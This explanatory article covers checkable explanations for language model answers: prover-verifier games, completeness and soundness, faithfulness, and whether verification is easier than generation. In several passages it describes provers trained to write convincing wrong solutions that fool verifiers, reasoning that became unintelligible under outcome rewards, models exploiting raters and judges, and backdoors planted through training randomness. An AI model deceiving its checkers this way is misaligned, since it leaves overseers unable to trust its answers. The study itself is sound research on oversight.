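# Legibility of language model outputs: checkable explanations for answers people cannot verify themselves

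## What is wrong with a correct answer that its user cannot read?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Given a question, it produces an answer, which may be prose, a mathematical proof or a working program. People now ask these models for things they could not have produced themselves, so they must decide whether to use answers they are poorly placed to judge. One proposed remedy is to have the model supply an explanation that the person, or a weaker program the person trusts, can check for errors. Researchers call a solution legible when a given reader can accept it if it is right and spot the error if it is wrong. The topic belongs to AI safety because people who supervise a model more capable than themselves cannot check its answers by solving the problems on their own.

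### A sorting program and its explanation

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, illustrate the problem with a bitonic sorter, a short program that sorts a list. They imagine a very capable but poorly aligned AI (one whose aims differ from its users' aims) that prioritizes efficiency over clarity when it writes code.

The computer scientist Ken Batcher devised the bitonic sorter in the 1960s. It sorts the first half of the list upwards and the second half downwards, so that the whole list rises and then falls. It then compares each number in the first half with the number in the same place in the second half, and swaps the two if the larger one comes first. After this pass, no number in the first half exceeds any number in the second, and each half has a shape on which the same step works. The program repeats the step on halves,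 quarters and so on until the list is in order. It sorts the two initial halves by the same method. *Sorting Networks* (Har-Peled, 2023) derives a recurrence for the number of comparisons, which gives 80 for a list of 16 numbers.

A few lines of code do all of this, but nothing in them explains why the result is a sorted list. Many programmers could not work out the reason from the code, and a person who cannot program would find it even harder. Hinze and Martin remark in *Batcher's odd-even merging network revealed* that a reader does not see at once that a closely related design sorts.

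Suppose such a person needs to sort lists of 16 numbers and has received code for this from a model. Testing the code on every possible order of 16 different numbers would take eight months at a million tests a second, because there are 16! (16 × 15 × 14 × ... × 1), or about 21 trillion, orders. Those tests would be enough only if the program's behavior depends only on the order of the numbers. For all the user knows, it might fail whenever one of the numbers is 27. Ruling out every such failure by testing alone would mean trying every possible list. If each number is a 32-bit integer, a standard size in computing, there are 2^512 possible lists, a number with 155 digits.

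Now suppose the code comes with an explanation that the program is a fixed network of comparisons. It compares the numbers in certain pairs of positions and swaps them if they are out of order, and the sequence of pairs is the same for every list. The zero-one principle is a theorem that if such a network sorts every list of 0s and 1s, it sorts every list. For 16 positions there are 2^16 = 65,536 lists of 0s and 1s, and the same machine can test them all in less than a tenth of a second.

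The documentation of djbsort (2026), a library of sorting programs, gives a short proof of this with an example. Suppose the network leaves 27 in front of 18 on some list. If we replace every number that is 27 or larger by 1 and every smaller number by 0, and run the network again, the 0s and 1s move as the original numbers did, because each comparison sends the smaller value one way and the larger the other, and the replacement never reverses the order of two values. In symbols, if f is the replacement, then min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)), and the same holds for the maximum. The output therefore has a 1 where the 27 stood, in front of a 0 where the 18 stood. Any list that the network sorts incorrectly yields a list of 0s and 1s that it also sorts incorrectly, so a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s correctly must sort every list correctly.

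With the explanation, the user has 65,536 tests to run and one claim about the code to confirm. The claim is that the positions compared may depend on the length of the list, but never on its values or the outcome of an earlier comparison. *8-7 The 0-1 sorting lemma and columnsort*, on walkccc.me, gives this condition as part of a textbook exercise. If the claim is false, passing the tests does not show that the code sorts correctly. A program that sorts lists of 0s and 1s but returns every other list unchanged would pass all 65,536 tests and still be useless. So the user has to establish from the code itself that it has no such branch and that every swap keeps both numbers. Passing the tests for 16 numbers does not show that the code can sort 17. The user also has to be sure that the tested code is the code that will run, and that the task called for ascending order.

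Someone who cannot read code can avoid much of this by asking for a list of pairs of positions instead of a program. Such a list describes a comparison network completely, according to an exercise in the textbook chapter *Sorting Networks*. Here the list has 80 pairs, and the first position in each pair receives the smaller number. A very short general-purpose program can apply any such list, and the list cannot contain a hidden condition. The user still has to trust the short program, but one competent person can check it once for everybody.

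The djbsort developers go further and start from the machine code that the processor runs. Their tools unroll this code into one long sequence of operations, rewrite the sequence until only "take the smaller" and "take the larger" remain, and report a failure if anything else is left over. The zero-one principle alone would require 2^64 tests for a list of 64 numbers, which would take more than half a million years at a million tests a second. The developers need far fewer because djbsort consists of steps that merge two sorted lists into one, and a merging step needs very few tests. For example, four tests are enough to show that a network merges any sorted list of three numbers with any sorted list of five. The developers verified four versions of the program this way, for every length from 0 to 1,024, in 71 minutes on a large server.

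### Ways to accept an answer

Sorting is a favourable case because a theorem happens to connect a fact about the code with a short list of tests. In general, someone who receives an answer can solve the problem again, test the answer, rely on the track record of whoever supplied it, or check an argument for it.

A user who could not have produced the answer cannot check it by solving the problem themselves. They can give the question to a second model and compare the answers. Agreement is evidence that the answer is correct only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may well share some.

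Testing is less demanding for the user, who has to recognise a good result but doesn't need to know how to obtain one. For example, anybody can see whether 16 numbers are in order. But testing can miss errors in the cases that nobody tries. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody can convincingly show that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to take its structure into account.

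A sample of tests may be a poor substitute for the full set. Parberry's *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* describes networks that sort every list of 0s and 1s except one. If such a network takes 16 numbers and the list it fails to sort contains eight 1s, it will fail on only one in 12,870 orderings of 16 different numbers. A user who tried a thousand random orderings would miss the fault more than nine times in ten. Many other answers, such as a proof or advice about a contract, can't be tested by running them.

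Most users of language models rely on a model's track record. Developers establish one with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known correct answers, called ground truth labels. For example, GSM8K, published by OpenAI researchers in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each with a single number as its answer. Models now do so well on it that the field regards it as saturated and tends to attribute the remaining errors to bad labels. There is some evidence for this. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports errors in about 5% of the questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) then identified invalid GSM8K questions that this revision had missed, and it lists incorrect answer keys among the kinds of fault it looked for. With that many doubtful questions, a score in the mid-nineties could come from a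 model that makes no mistakes or from one that makes several in every hundred answers.

The main weakness of a record, even one with better labels, is that it gives an error rate without identifying which answers are wrong. Small error rates also add up when an answer has many parts. Dijkstra put the chance that a program of N components is correct at roughly p^N, where p is the chance that a single component is correct. With 100 components that are each 99% likely to be correct, the whole program has about a 37% chance of being correct. A benchmark can also only contain questions to which somebody already knows the answer, so there may be no record for the questions on which a user most needs help, where no person has a reliable answer.

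The remaining option is to check an argument for the answer. This can work for someone who could not have found the answer, because following a line of reasoning is often easier than inventing it. Language models already produce text that looks like an argument. This text, usually called a chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Developers encourage models to write these steps chiefly because they make the final answers more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues observe that a chain of thought can also serve as a justification of the answer, but that nothing guarantees that it is legible.

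One reason is how developers improve models at such tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. For example, Kirchner and colleagues used a program to grade answers to grade-school math problems of the GSM8K type. It compared the final number with the ground truth label and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A solution with garbled steps therefore gets the same score as a clear one if both reach the correct number.

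An argument can fail in other ways. It may use ideas the reader does not know, or be too long to follow in the time available. A mathematician who asks for a proof may be unable to understand one written in a formal language, even if a computer has checked every line. The argument may also contain a mistake that the reader overlooks. Or it may be sound but about something else, as when an accurate explanation of bitonic sorters accompanies code that does not implement one.

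### Wrong, unreadable and misleading

A GSM8K-style problem can show the difference between three situations that need different remedies. The problem comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), which summarizes work by Kirchner and colleagues. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? Shawna is 9, so he is 45.

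The answer may be wrong. In one published solution, the model correctly works out that Shawna is 9, then writes that 5 times 9 is 36 and gives 36 as the father's age. The researchers had instructed the model to write a convincing wrong solution, but anyone who checks the multiplication will reject this one. Without the written steps, the number 36 would give the reader no hint of where to look for the error.

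An answer can also be correct when its working is unreadable. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and late in training the text became largely unintelligible while the answers stayed correct. A reader who finds 45 at the end of such a text can either reject it and lose a correct answer, or accept it for some reason other than the text. The same reason would have led the reader to accept a wrong answer, such as 36, after an equally garbled text, so the decision to accept the answer does not depend on whether it is correct.

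Whether a text is readable depends on the reader, which can be a person or a software tool. The djbsort developers' own tools once rejected a correct program that put two 64-bit numbers in order on a 32-bit processor. The compiler (the software that turns source code into machine code) had split each number into two halves, producing more than twenty lines of arithmetic instead of the one "smaller" and one "larger" operation that the tools could recognise. After the developers changed the tools to recognise the new pattern, the same program passed.

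In the remaining situation, the explanation reads well and leads the reader to accept a wrong answer. Another of OpenAI's examples states the problem correctly, calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, and concludes that her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the father is three times as old as Shawna, not five, so he is 45. A reader who checks the arithmetic without going back to the question will miss the mistake. The prose is about as clear as that of the correct solutions, so a training method that rewarded only clarity would not favor 45 over 75.

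## What does it mean for an answer to be legible?

Kirchner and colleagues call an explanation legible if a person, or another trusted system, can understand it well enough to spot any error it might contain. They compare such an explanation to a court's written opinion, which explains a decision so that people have grounds to trust it. Clear prose alone doesn't make an answer legible, since the solution that gives Shawna's father's age as 75 is about as easy to read as the one that gives it as 45.

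"Any error it might contain" is a demanding condition because it concerns solutions the reader has not seen. When someone accepts a correct solution, we learn little about whether they could check it, since a person who accepts everything would do the same. To find out, we would have to show them similar solutions with mistakes and count how many they reject. The formal definition includes this test.

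### Completeness and soundness

The definition pairs a stronger, untrusted model that writes solutions (the prover) with a weaker, trusted model or person that judges them (the verifier). Kirchner and colleagues adapt their two conditions from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies what a limited checker can establish by interacting with a powerful party it does not trust.

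Let x be a problem and π(x) the solution that the prover π writes for it, including a final answer. The verifier reads a problem x and a solution z and returns a score v(x, z) between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). Let C(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z matches the ground truth label and 0 if it does not. The conditions are then:

- Completeness: for every problem x, C(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1. The prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solution.
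- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ in some class H, if C(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. No prover in the class can get an incorrect solution accepted.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A verifier can satisfy completeness by accepting everything, if the prover is always right, or satisfy soundness by rejecting everything.

Completeness concerns the solutions of one cooperative prover, whereas soundness covers every prover in H. The verifier is therefore free to reject a correct solution from anybody else, perhaps because it skips steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, describe the verifier as having a protocol to which the prover must conform. (They also drop the demand that the prover always be right.)

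Rejecting an explanation therefore does not show that the answer is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who wants to know whether a maze has a way through. An AI answers yes and draws a path. If the path runs from the entrance to the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. If it crosses a wall, the person can dismiss the path, but the maze may still have a way through.

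No person or neural network meets the two conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues work with relaxed versions. The cooperative prover should be right with high probability on the kind of problem in question, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions. The verifier should also have a low false acceptance rate, meaning that it accepts only a small share of incorrect solutions, even when a prover has written them to be convincing. The researchers concentrate on incorrect solutions that resemble honest ones, because they want the verifier to catch small errors that overturn the conclusion. They can measure the false acceptance rate only against provers that have searched for a limited time for solutions that fool the verifier, and they acknowledge that they have no simple way to test it against every prover in the class. A prover that searches for longer could therefore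 fool the verifier much more often than the measured rate.

### Legible to whom, in what time, and against which writers?

Under this definition, a solution's legibility depends on the reader as well as the text, starting with what the reader knows. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes experiments in which one language model defends an answer and another challenges it. When the challenger is near the limit of its competence, it may reject sound arguments that it cannot follow and accept flawed ones whose errors it cannot see, so completeness and soundness can fail together. The challenger's verdicts were close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The paper attributes this to a lack of subject knowledge.

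Legibility also depends on how much time the reader has. Kirchner and colleagues gave their human judges 45 seconds per solution, so their results describe legibility under that limit. A solution that a reader cannot check in 45 seconds may be easy to check in ten minutes.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the two conditions to a person who makes mistakes. A review meets its standard if the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Whether a person can reach given values of δ and γ depends on their expertise, the effort they can spend, the mental load of each check and how soon they tire. A review of a long solution can fail this standard even if every step is easy. Suppose a correct proof has 20 steps, and the reader rejects the whole proof as soon as one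 step looks wrong. If the reader judges each step correctly 98% of the time, regardless of the earlier steps, they will accept the proof with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%.

The remaining choice is which possible writers to include in the class H. Kirchner and colleagues limit H to the cooperative prover's model family, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. Kim and Lee require the verifier to reject every possible text with a wrong final answer, whoever writes it. Zhang and colleagues want their limit on false acceptance to hold whatever strategy the model uses. If H contains every function from problems to solutions, the narrower and broader requirements are equivalent, because any wrong text is then the output of some prover in H.

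With a smaller class of provers, a verifier can be sound merely because none of them is good enough at deception. A reader might catch every error that today's models can disguise but miss those of a more persuasive successor. The earlier evidence of soundness would then no longer apply, even though the reader's ability had not changed.

### Cases that test the definition

A verifier who can solve the problem can check a bare answer. For the question about Shawna's father, an adult can do the arithmetic, accept 45, and reject 36 and 75. Completeness and soundness both hold without an explanation, so the definition does not require the explanation to help the verifier.

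The function C gives 1 to every solution with a correct final answer and 0 to every other, so it would be a perfect verifier however hard the problems are. Kim and Lee call a prover checkable if a suitable verifier exists, and C would qualify whatever the prover wrote. The definition is therefore informative only if the verifier must be too weak to solve the problems alone. Kirchner and colleagues assume this about their verifier, but the assumption isn't part of the two conditions. Grade-school problems fit the assumption poorly when the judges are human, because most adults could solve many of them unaided, though perhaps not within 45 seconds.

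One way to tell whether an explanation contributes anything is to compare what a reader can do with and without it. In the maze example, a person who is given a path only has to follow it instead of solving the maze. Fok and Weld argue that even 90% of the path might be worth having, because it makes checking easier. Other researchers have built measures on related ideas. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures "sufficiency of reasoning" by whether a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning with and without the question. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures "transfer utility" by whether a weaker model can finish the problem from part of the reasoning.

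Another difficulty is that a solution can reach the right answer through wrong working. Suppose a model writes that Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 5 × 3 = 15 and her father is 3 × 15 = 45. It has swapped the two multipliers, and the mistakes cancel. Because C looks only at the final answer, this solution counts as correct, and completeness requires the verifier to accept it if it comes from the cooperative prover. A careful person would reject it. Kirchner and colleagues told their human judges to assess the solution rather than the final answer, so the formula and the experiment with people measure slightly different things. Accepting the solution is harmless if the reader only wants the father's age, but a reader who overlooks swapped multipliers here will probably overlook them in a problem where the mistakes do not cancel.

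*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was right. The fluent solution that ends in 75 is plausible, but it is legible only to someone who compares it with the question. A wrong solution can be legible, and an obvious slip such as 5 × 9 = 36 is legible to almost anybody. The essay *epistemic legibility* (2022) calls such errors "legibly wrong", meaning that somebody can point to the fault, often quite simply. If a claim is illegible, its audience cannot tell whether it is right.

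A proof can also be easy to check and teach the reader nothing. A user who has tested the 80 pairs of positions on every list of 0s and 1s has proved that they sort any 16 numbers, but still doesn't know why comparing those positions in that order works, and couldn't design a network for 32 numbers. The explanation based on lists that rise and then fall provides that understanding, which a programmer adapting the code would need, though someone who only wants the list sorted may not. Completeness and soundness don't distinguish between the two proofs if the user can check both. Kirchner and colleagues concede that these conditions may not capture everything people want from legibility.

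### Readability

Other authors use "legible" in a weaker sense. For Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a chain of thought is legible if a human can read and follow the reasoning, even if that reasoning is confused or mistaken. They want to know whether someone monitoring a model could notice it planning something harmful. They have a language model grade each text's legibility from 0 to 4, where 0 means the text is gibberish or in a different language from the question, and 4 means it is easy to follow throughout. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the answer. A full derivation in a language the user cannot read could therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

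To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues took good chains of thought and damaged them, for example by encoding the text or replacing words with random ones. Legibility scores fell from near the maximum to half the maximum or less. They then graded five models' chains of thought on difficult questions the models had answered correctly. Average legibility scores were between 97% and just under 100% of the maximum.

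The scale measures readability, so these figures do not show that readers would catch errors. The grader never saw a solution with a wrong final answer, no prover was trying to mislead it, and the scale does not penalise faulty reasoning that is easy to follow. People usually need readable text to check an argument, but readability is not enough. Software such as a proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, may not need readable text.

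Legibility has no settled definition yet. According to Roytburg and colleagues, Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) uses an AI judge to look for meaningless text. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence about legibility but use different working definitions of it. They recommend that developers publish an average score on the 0-to-4 scale, and they specify that the score covers only readability, with correctness and faithfulness left to other measures.

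### Faithfulness and explainability

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and warn that confusing the two is dangerous. Explainability is the broader aim of explaining a model's reasoning, whether right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues contrast explainability with legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution without knowing how the model found it.

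An explanation can be checkable without being faithful. Fok and Weld compare this to people who solve a problem by quick intuition and justify the answer afterwards with slower reasoning. The justification does not describe how they found the answer, but it may still be a good argument. A faithful explanation can also be impossible to check. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so a list of its weights is a faithful account of how it makes predictions. But if the list is very long, nobody can use it to verify a particular prediction.

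Yu and colleagues give examples where the two properties rise or fall together. They cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and checked whether its answer changed. If the model gives the same answer with almost none of its reasoning, that reasoning probably did not produce the answer. On geometry problems, training tended to produce concrete calculations that affected the answer and that another model could use to reach it. On problems about rearranging a matrix (a grid of numbers), the reasoning often shrank to a vague plan that did neither, even when accuracy improved. The test covers only part of faithfulness, because a text can influence an answer without describing how the model computed it.

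| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | A geometry solution with explicit line equations that the model used to find its answer | A valid path through a maze, drawn by a model that had guessed there was a way through |
| **Not checkable** | The complete weights of a very large linear model | A vague plan for rearranging a matrix, from a model that found the answer by a shortcut |

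Someone deciding whether to accept a single answer needs an explanation from the top row. A valid path settles the question about the maze even if the model began with a guess. Fok and Weld support this view with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, where the AI's answers and confidence scores had produced the benefit without explanations. However, because the classification was Fok and Weld's own judgment, the table is weaker evidence than an experiment that directly varied whether people could use the explanations to verify answers.

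Faithfulness matters more for learning about the model. Developers who want to find a fault in it or predict how it will behave on new problems need to know how it reaches its answers. If the model guessed an answer and then drew a correct path, the path could mislead them about its ability to solve mazes.

Reading a model's steps is a poor way to tell which ones affected its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model's solution to a competition geometry problem. At one point the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of a point. The two remarks look equally important. To measure their effect, Du and colleagues restarted the model many times from just before and just after each remark and counted how often it reached its original answer, which was correct.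 The earlier remark made no difference. The later one led the model to find a sign error and raised the proportion from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that read such solutions and tried to pick out the steps that mattered were far less accurate than the measurements would have allowed. Even after special training, they did poorly on solutions that ended in a correct answer.

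## Why would a checkable explanation justify trust?

Completeness and soundness describe how a reader responds to solutions. Someone who has no other way to judge an answer also needs a reason to rely on that response. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Checking a good explanation is easier than finding the answer.
2. A wrong explanation rarely gets past the checker.
3. The model can supply good explanations for the correct answers it finds.
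4. So if the checker accepts an explanation, that is evidence that the answer is correct.

Kirchner and colleagues' comparison with courts can be explained in the same way. Reading a written opinion takes much less work than hearing the case. A judge with a good legal reason for a decision can usually write it down. The losing party's lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes in the opinion, and if nobody finds one, the public has some reason to think the court decided correctly. But an opinion can misdescribe the evidence, and a reader who was not in the courtroom may not notice. Someone who asks a language model for advice also has no opposing lawyer to check the answer for errors.

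### What complexity theory supports

The best support for the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding it comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose we want two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. One way is to divide 8,633 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, until we reach the 24th prime, 89, which divides it exactly. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes a single multiplication.

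The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows as numbers get larger. In 2009 a team factored RSA-768, a number with 232 digits. According to *Integer factorization records*, this took the equivalent of almost 2,000 years of computing on a single processor core, whereas any laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, gives the larger factor of RSA-260, which Eric Lu factored on 3 September 2026, and anyone can check that factor by division. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), finding the factors of the product of two 1,000-digit primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second.

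Complexity theorists call the factors a certificate. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and if they are right, some answers are easy to check but hard to find. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check candidates can also find an answer by trying them one after another, so finding an answer is harder than checking one only because the search takes more computation.

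Nobody has proved that the search always takes a lot of computation. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, needs exponential time. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, as discussed on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). We still know of no way to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, but finding a solution turned out to be easier than most experts had assumed.

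Even if P and NP differ, that tells us little about whether a particular person can check a particular argument. NP by definition contains only questions with easily checked certificates, so we can't infer from it how common such questions are. The theory also concerns the worst case, so many individual 3-SAT problems may be easy even if no fast method solves them all. And a computer checks a certificate exactly, whereas a person reading an informal argument judges it approximately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* concludes from this that selecting outputs by such a judgment raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is correct.

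Some truths may have no short proof. A filled-in grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a kind of proof that stays short for every very large Sudoku without one, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists. The claim that a program has no bugs, like many claims people care about, is also a claim that something doesn't exist, so a single example can disprove it but not prove it.

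Experiments with language models agree with the theory about where checking helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models judge one another's answers on nine sets of problems. For each pair of models they calculated how much more often the accepted answers were correct than the answers as a whole. The improvement was larger for mathematics, Sudoku and 3-SAT than for questions that depend on knowing facts about science or society. Lu and colleagues explain that judging an answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as answering it. (There can be a gap for facts too, since people often recognise a name they could not recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats this as a separate phenomenon from the difficulty of search.)

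### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike, one of Kirchner's co-authors, argued in December 2022 that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life as well as in formal problems. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he observes that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers spend far less time assessing work than their employees spend doing it. His plan relies on this difference, because he wanted AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe and people to evaluate the results.

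His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews together take about 12 hours, yet separate committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers. This agreement is limited evidence that the reviews are reliable, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree on a paper because both have missed the same mistake.

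Leike gives exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden backdoor in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. Reviewers who are afraid to run code before approving it may find it easier to write their own.

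The alignment researcher John Wentworth takes the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a June 2024 post about his disagreement with fellow researcher Paul Christiano. He expects that if he thoroughly researched any of the things he has bought for his house, he would usually find a flaw that he had missed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers miss such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects safety research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed flaws, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

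In the discussion under the post, he imagines receiving a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is best for him. He could not check it, because he does not understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. He also imagines a contractor sending him a large piece of code. Stating what he wants from the code precisely enough for a formal check could take as much work as writing it.

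One reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objects that Wentworth's examples count against "verification is easy", when the claim in dispute is "verification is easier than generation". A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults still finds it much easier to choose one than to build one. The objection is fair, but the comparative claim is too weak to justify trust in an answer. If a proof takes ten years to find and one year to check, checking is easier, but most users still can't do it. They need a check that they can complete and that covers everything the answer has to get right. Wentworth makes a similar point about AI risk when he replies that if safety depends on a property nobody can easily verify, that property alone is enough to block delegation.

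Wentworth's examples count less against checking explanations than against checking products in general. A refrigerator comes with no argument for its quality, so a buyer must take it or leave it, but the reader of a solution can refuse anything unclear. Anybody can write a computer program that eventually stops, though no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A reviewer doesn't need such a method, because they can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a clearer one. Another commenter on his post applies this to code review, arguing that the risky code is what a good reviewer feels sure about after overlooking something. Code that leaves them unsure is not very risky, since they will ask for an explanation or a simpler version.

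*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models write proof steps with how well they judge them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Most of the problems had no short final answer to compare with a key. Human experts labelled 1,860 steps from 200 of the solutions and found 58% of them correct. Each model then judged the steps it had written. On almost every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly.

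Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. However, a model that called every step correct would be right exactly as often as it had written a correct step. To do better, it only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones. The three models could therefore tell good steps from bad to some extent, but they could still have missed many errors.

### How much acceptance is worth

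Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and half of a model's solutions are correct. Out of 100 solutions, the checker accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so the probability that an accepted solution is correct is 45/55, or 82%. On harder problems, where only 20 solutions in 100 are correct, the same checker accepts 18 correct solutions and 16 wrong ones, and the probability falls to 53%. If the checker accepted only 2% of wrong solutions, it would let through an average of 1.6 wrong ones instead of 16, and the probability would rise to 92%.

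In general, let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then

P(correct | accepted) = ap / (ap + f(1 − p)).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same quantities to analyse systems that generate many candidate answers and submit one that a verifier has accepted. With a fixed at 90%, the formula gives:

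| Share of solutions that are correct | Accepted solution is correct, if f = 20% | Accepted solution is correct, if f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 20% | 53% | 92% |
| 5% | 19% | 70% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by a/f. In the first example, this factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Accepting every correct solution would raise it only to 5, while reducing false acceptance to 2% would raise it to 45. If a and f are equal, acceptance is no evidence of correctness, and some real checkers come close to this. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps in their collection and 86% of the incorrect ones. Its acceptance of a step therefore raised the probability that the step was correct from 58% to about 61%.

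Users rarely know p for their own question, and it is likely to be low on the hard problems where they most need help. It may also be lower than they think if they keep asking until a solution passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a problem needs before the verifier accepts one, the more likely that acceptance is a mistake, because a long run of rejections suggests that correct solutions to that problem are rare. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. Easy tasks needed only a few attempts, and false positives were more common among the tasks that needed more. When buggy programs carried a penalty, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

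The false acceptance rate also depends on who writes the solutions. A checker might accept 2% of wrong solutions when the errors are careless slips, but half of them when the writer has chosen the errors that look most convincing. If 20 of 100 solutions were correct, the checker in the second case would accept 18 of those and 40 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 31% of the accepted solutions would be correct, while a user who relied on the 2% figure would expect 92%.

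The argument for trust rests mainly on soundness, meaning that the checker does not accept persuasive errors. When a checker wrongly rejects a correct solution, the user knows they have no accepted answer and can ask for a better explanation, but when it accepts a wrong one, the user has no signal to look again. Like the work of Zhang and colleagues, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a standard that must hold against deception: even a model trained to fool the verifier should not be able to do so systematically. It argues that only formal settings, such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games, have such verifiers today, and that with enough training a model can exploit both human raters and AI judges.

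### Correct answers without good explanations

A model might give a correct answer without being able to show why it is correct. Leike considers a system that predicts biological processes in detail but cannot explain them well. It could design a drug that works, but people could confirm the drug's safety only through trials, which might miss a side effect that takes many years to appear.

Leike also imagines a model that writes a program relying on its "intuition" that a certain number is prime. A reviewer who sees no evidence that the number is prime should discard the program, whether the intuition is right or the model is trying to slip in a bug. Users would then have to use a slower program or do the work themselves. For prime numbers, there are statistical tests that people can understand and accept as evidence, but Leike concedes that other tasks may have no equivalent.

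Missing explanations mostly make a strict checker less useful. Suppose a model can explain only a third of its correct answers well enough, so the checker accepts 30% of correct solutions instead of 90%. If a fifth of all solutions are correct and the checker accepts 2% of the incorrect ones, an accepted solution is still correct 79% of the time. But the user loses 14 of every 20 correct answers, and may be tempted to accept weaker explanations to recover some of them.

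### When a weaker model does the checking

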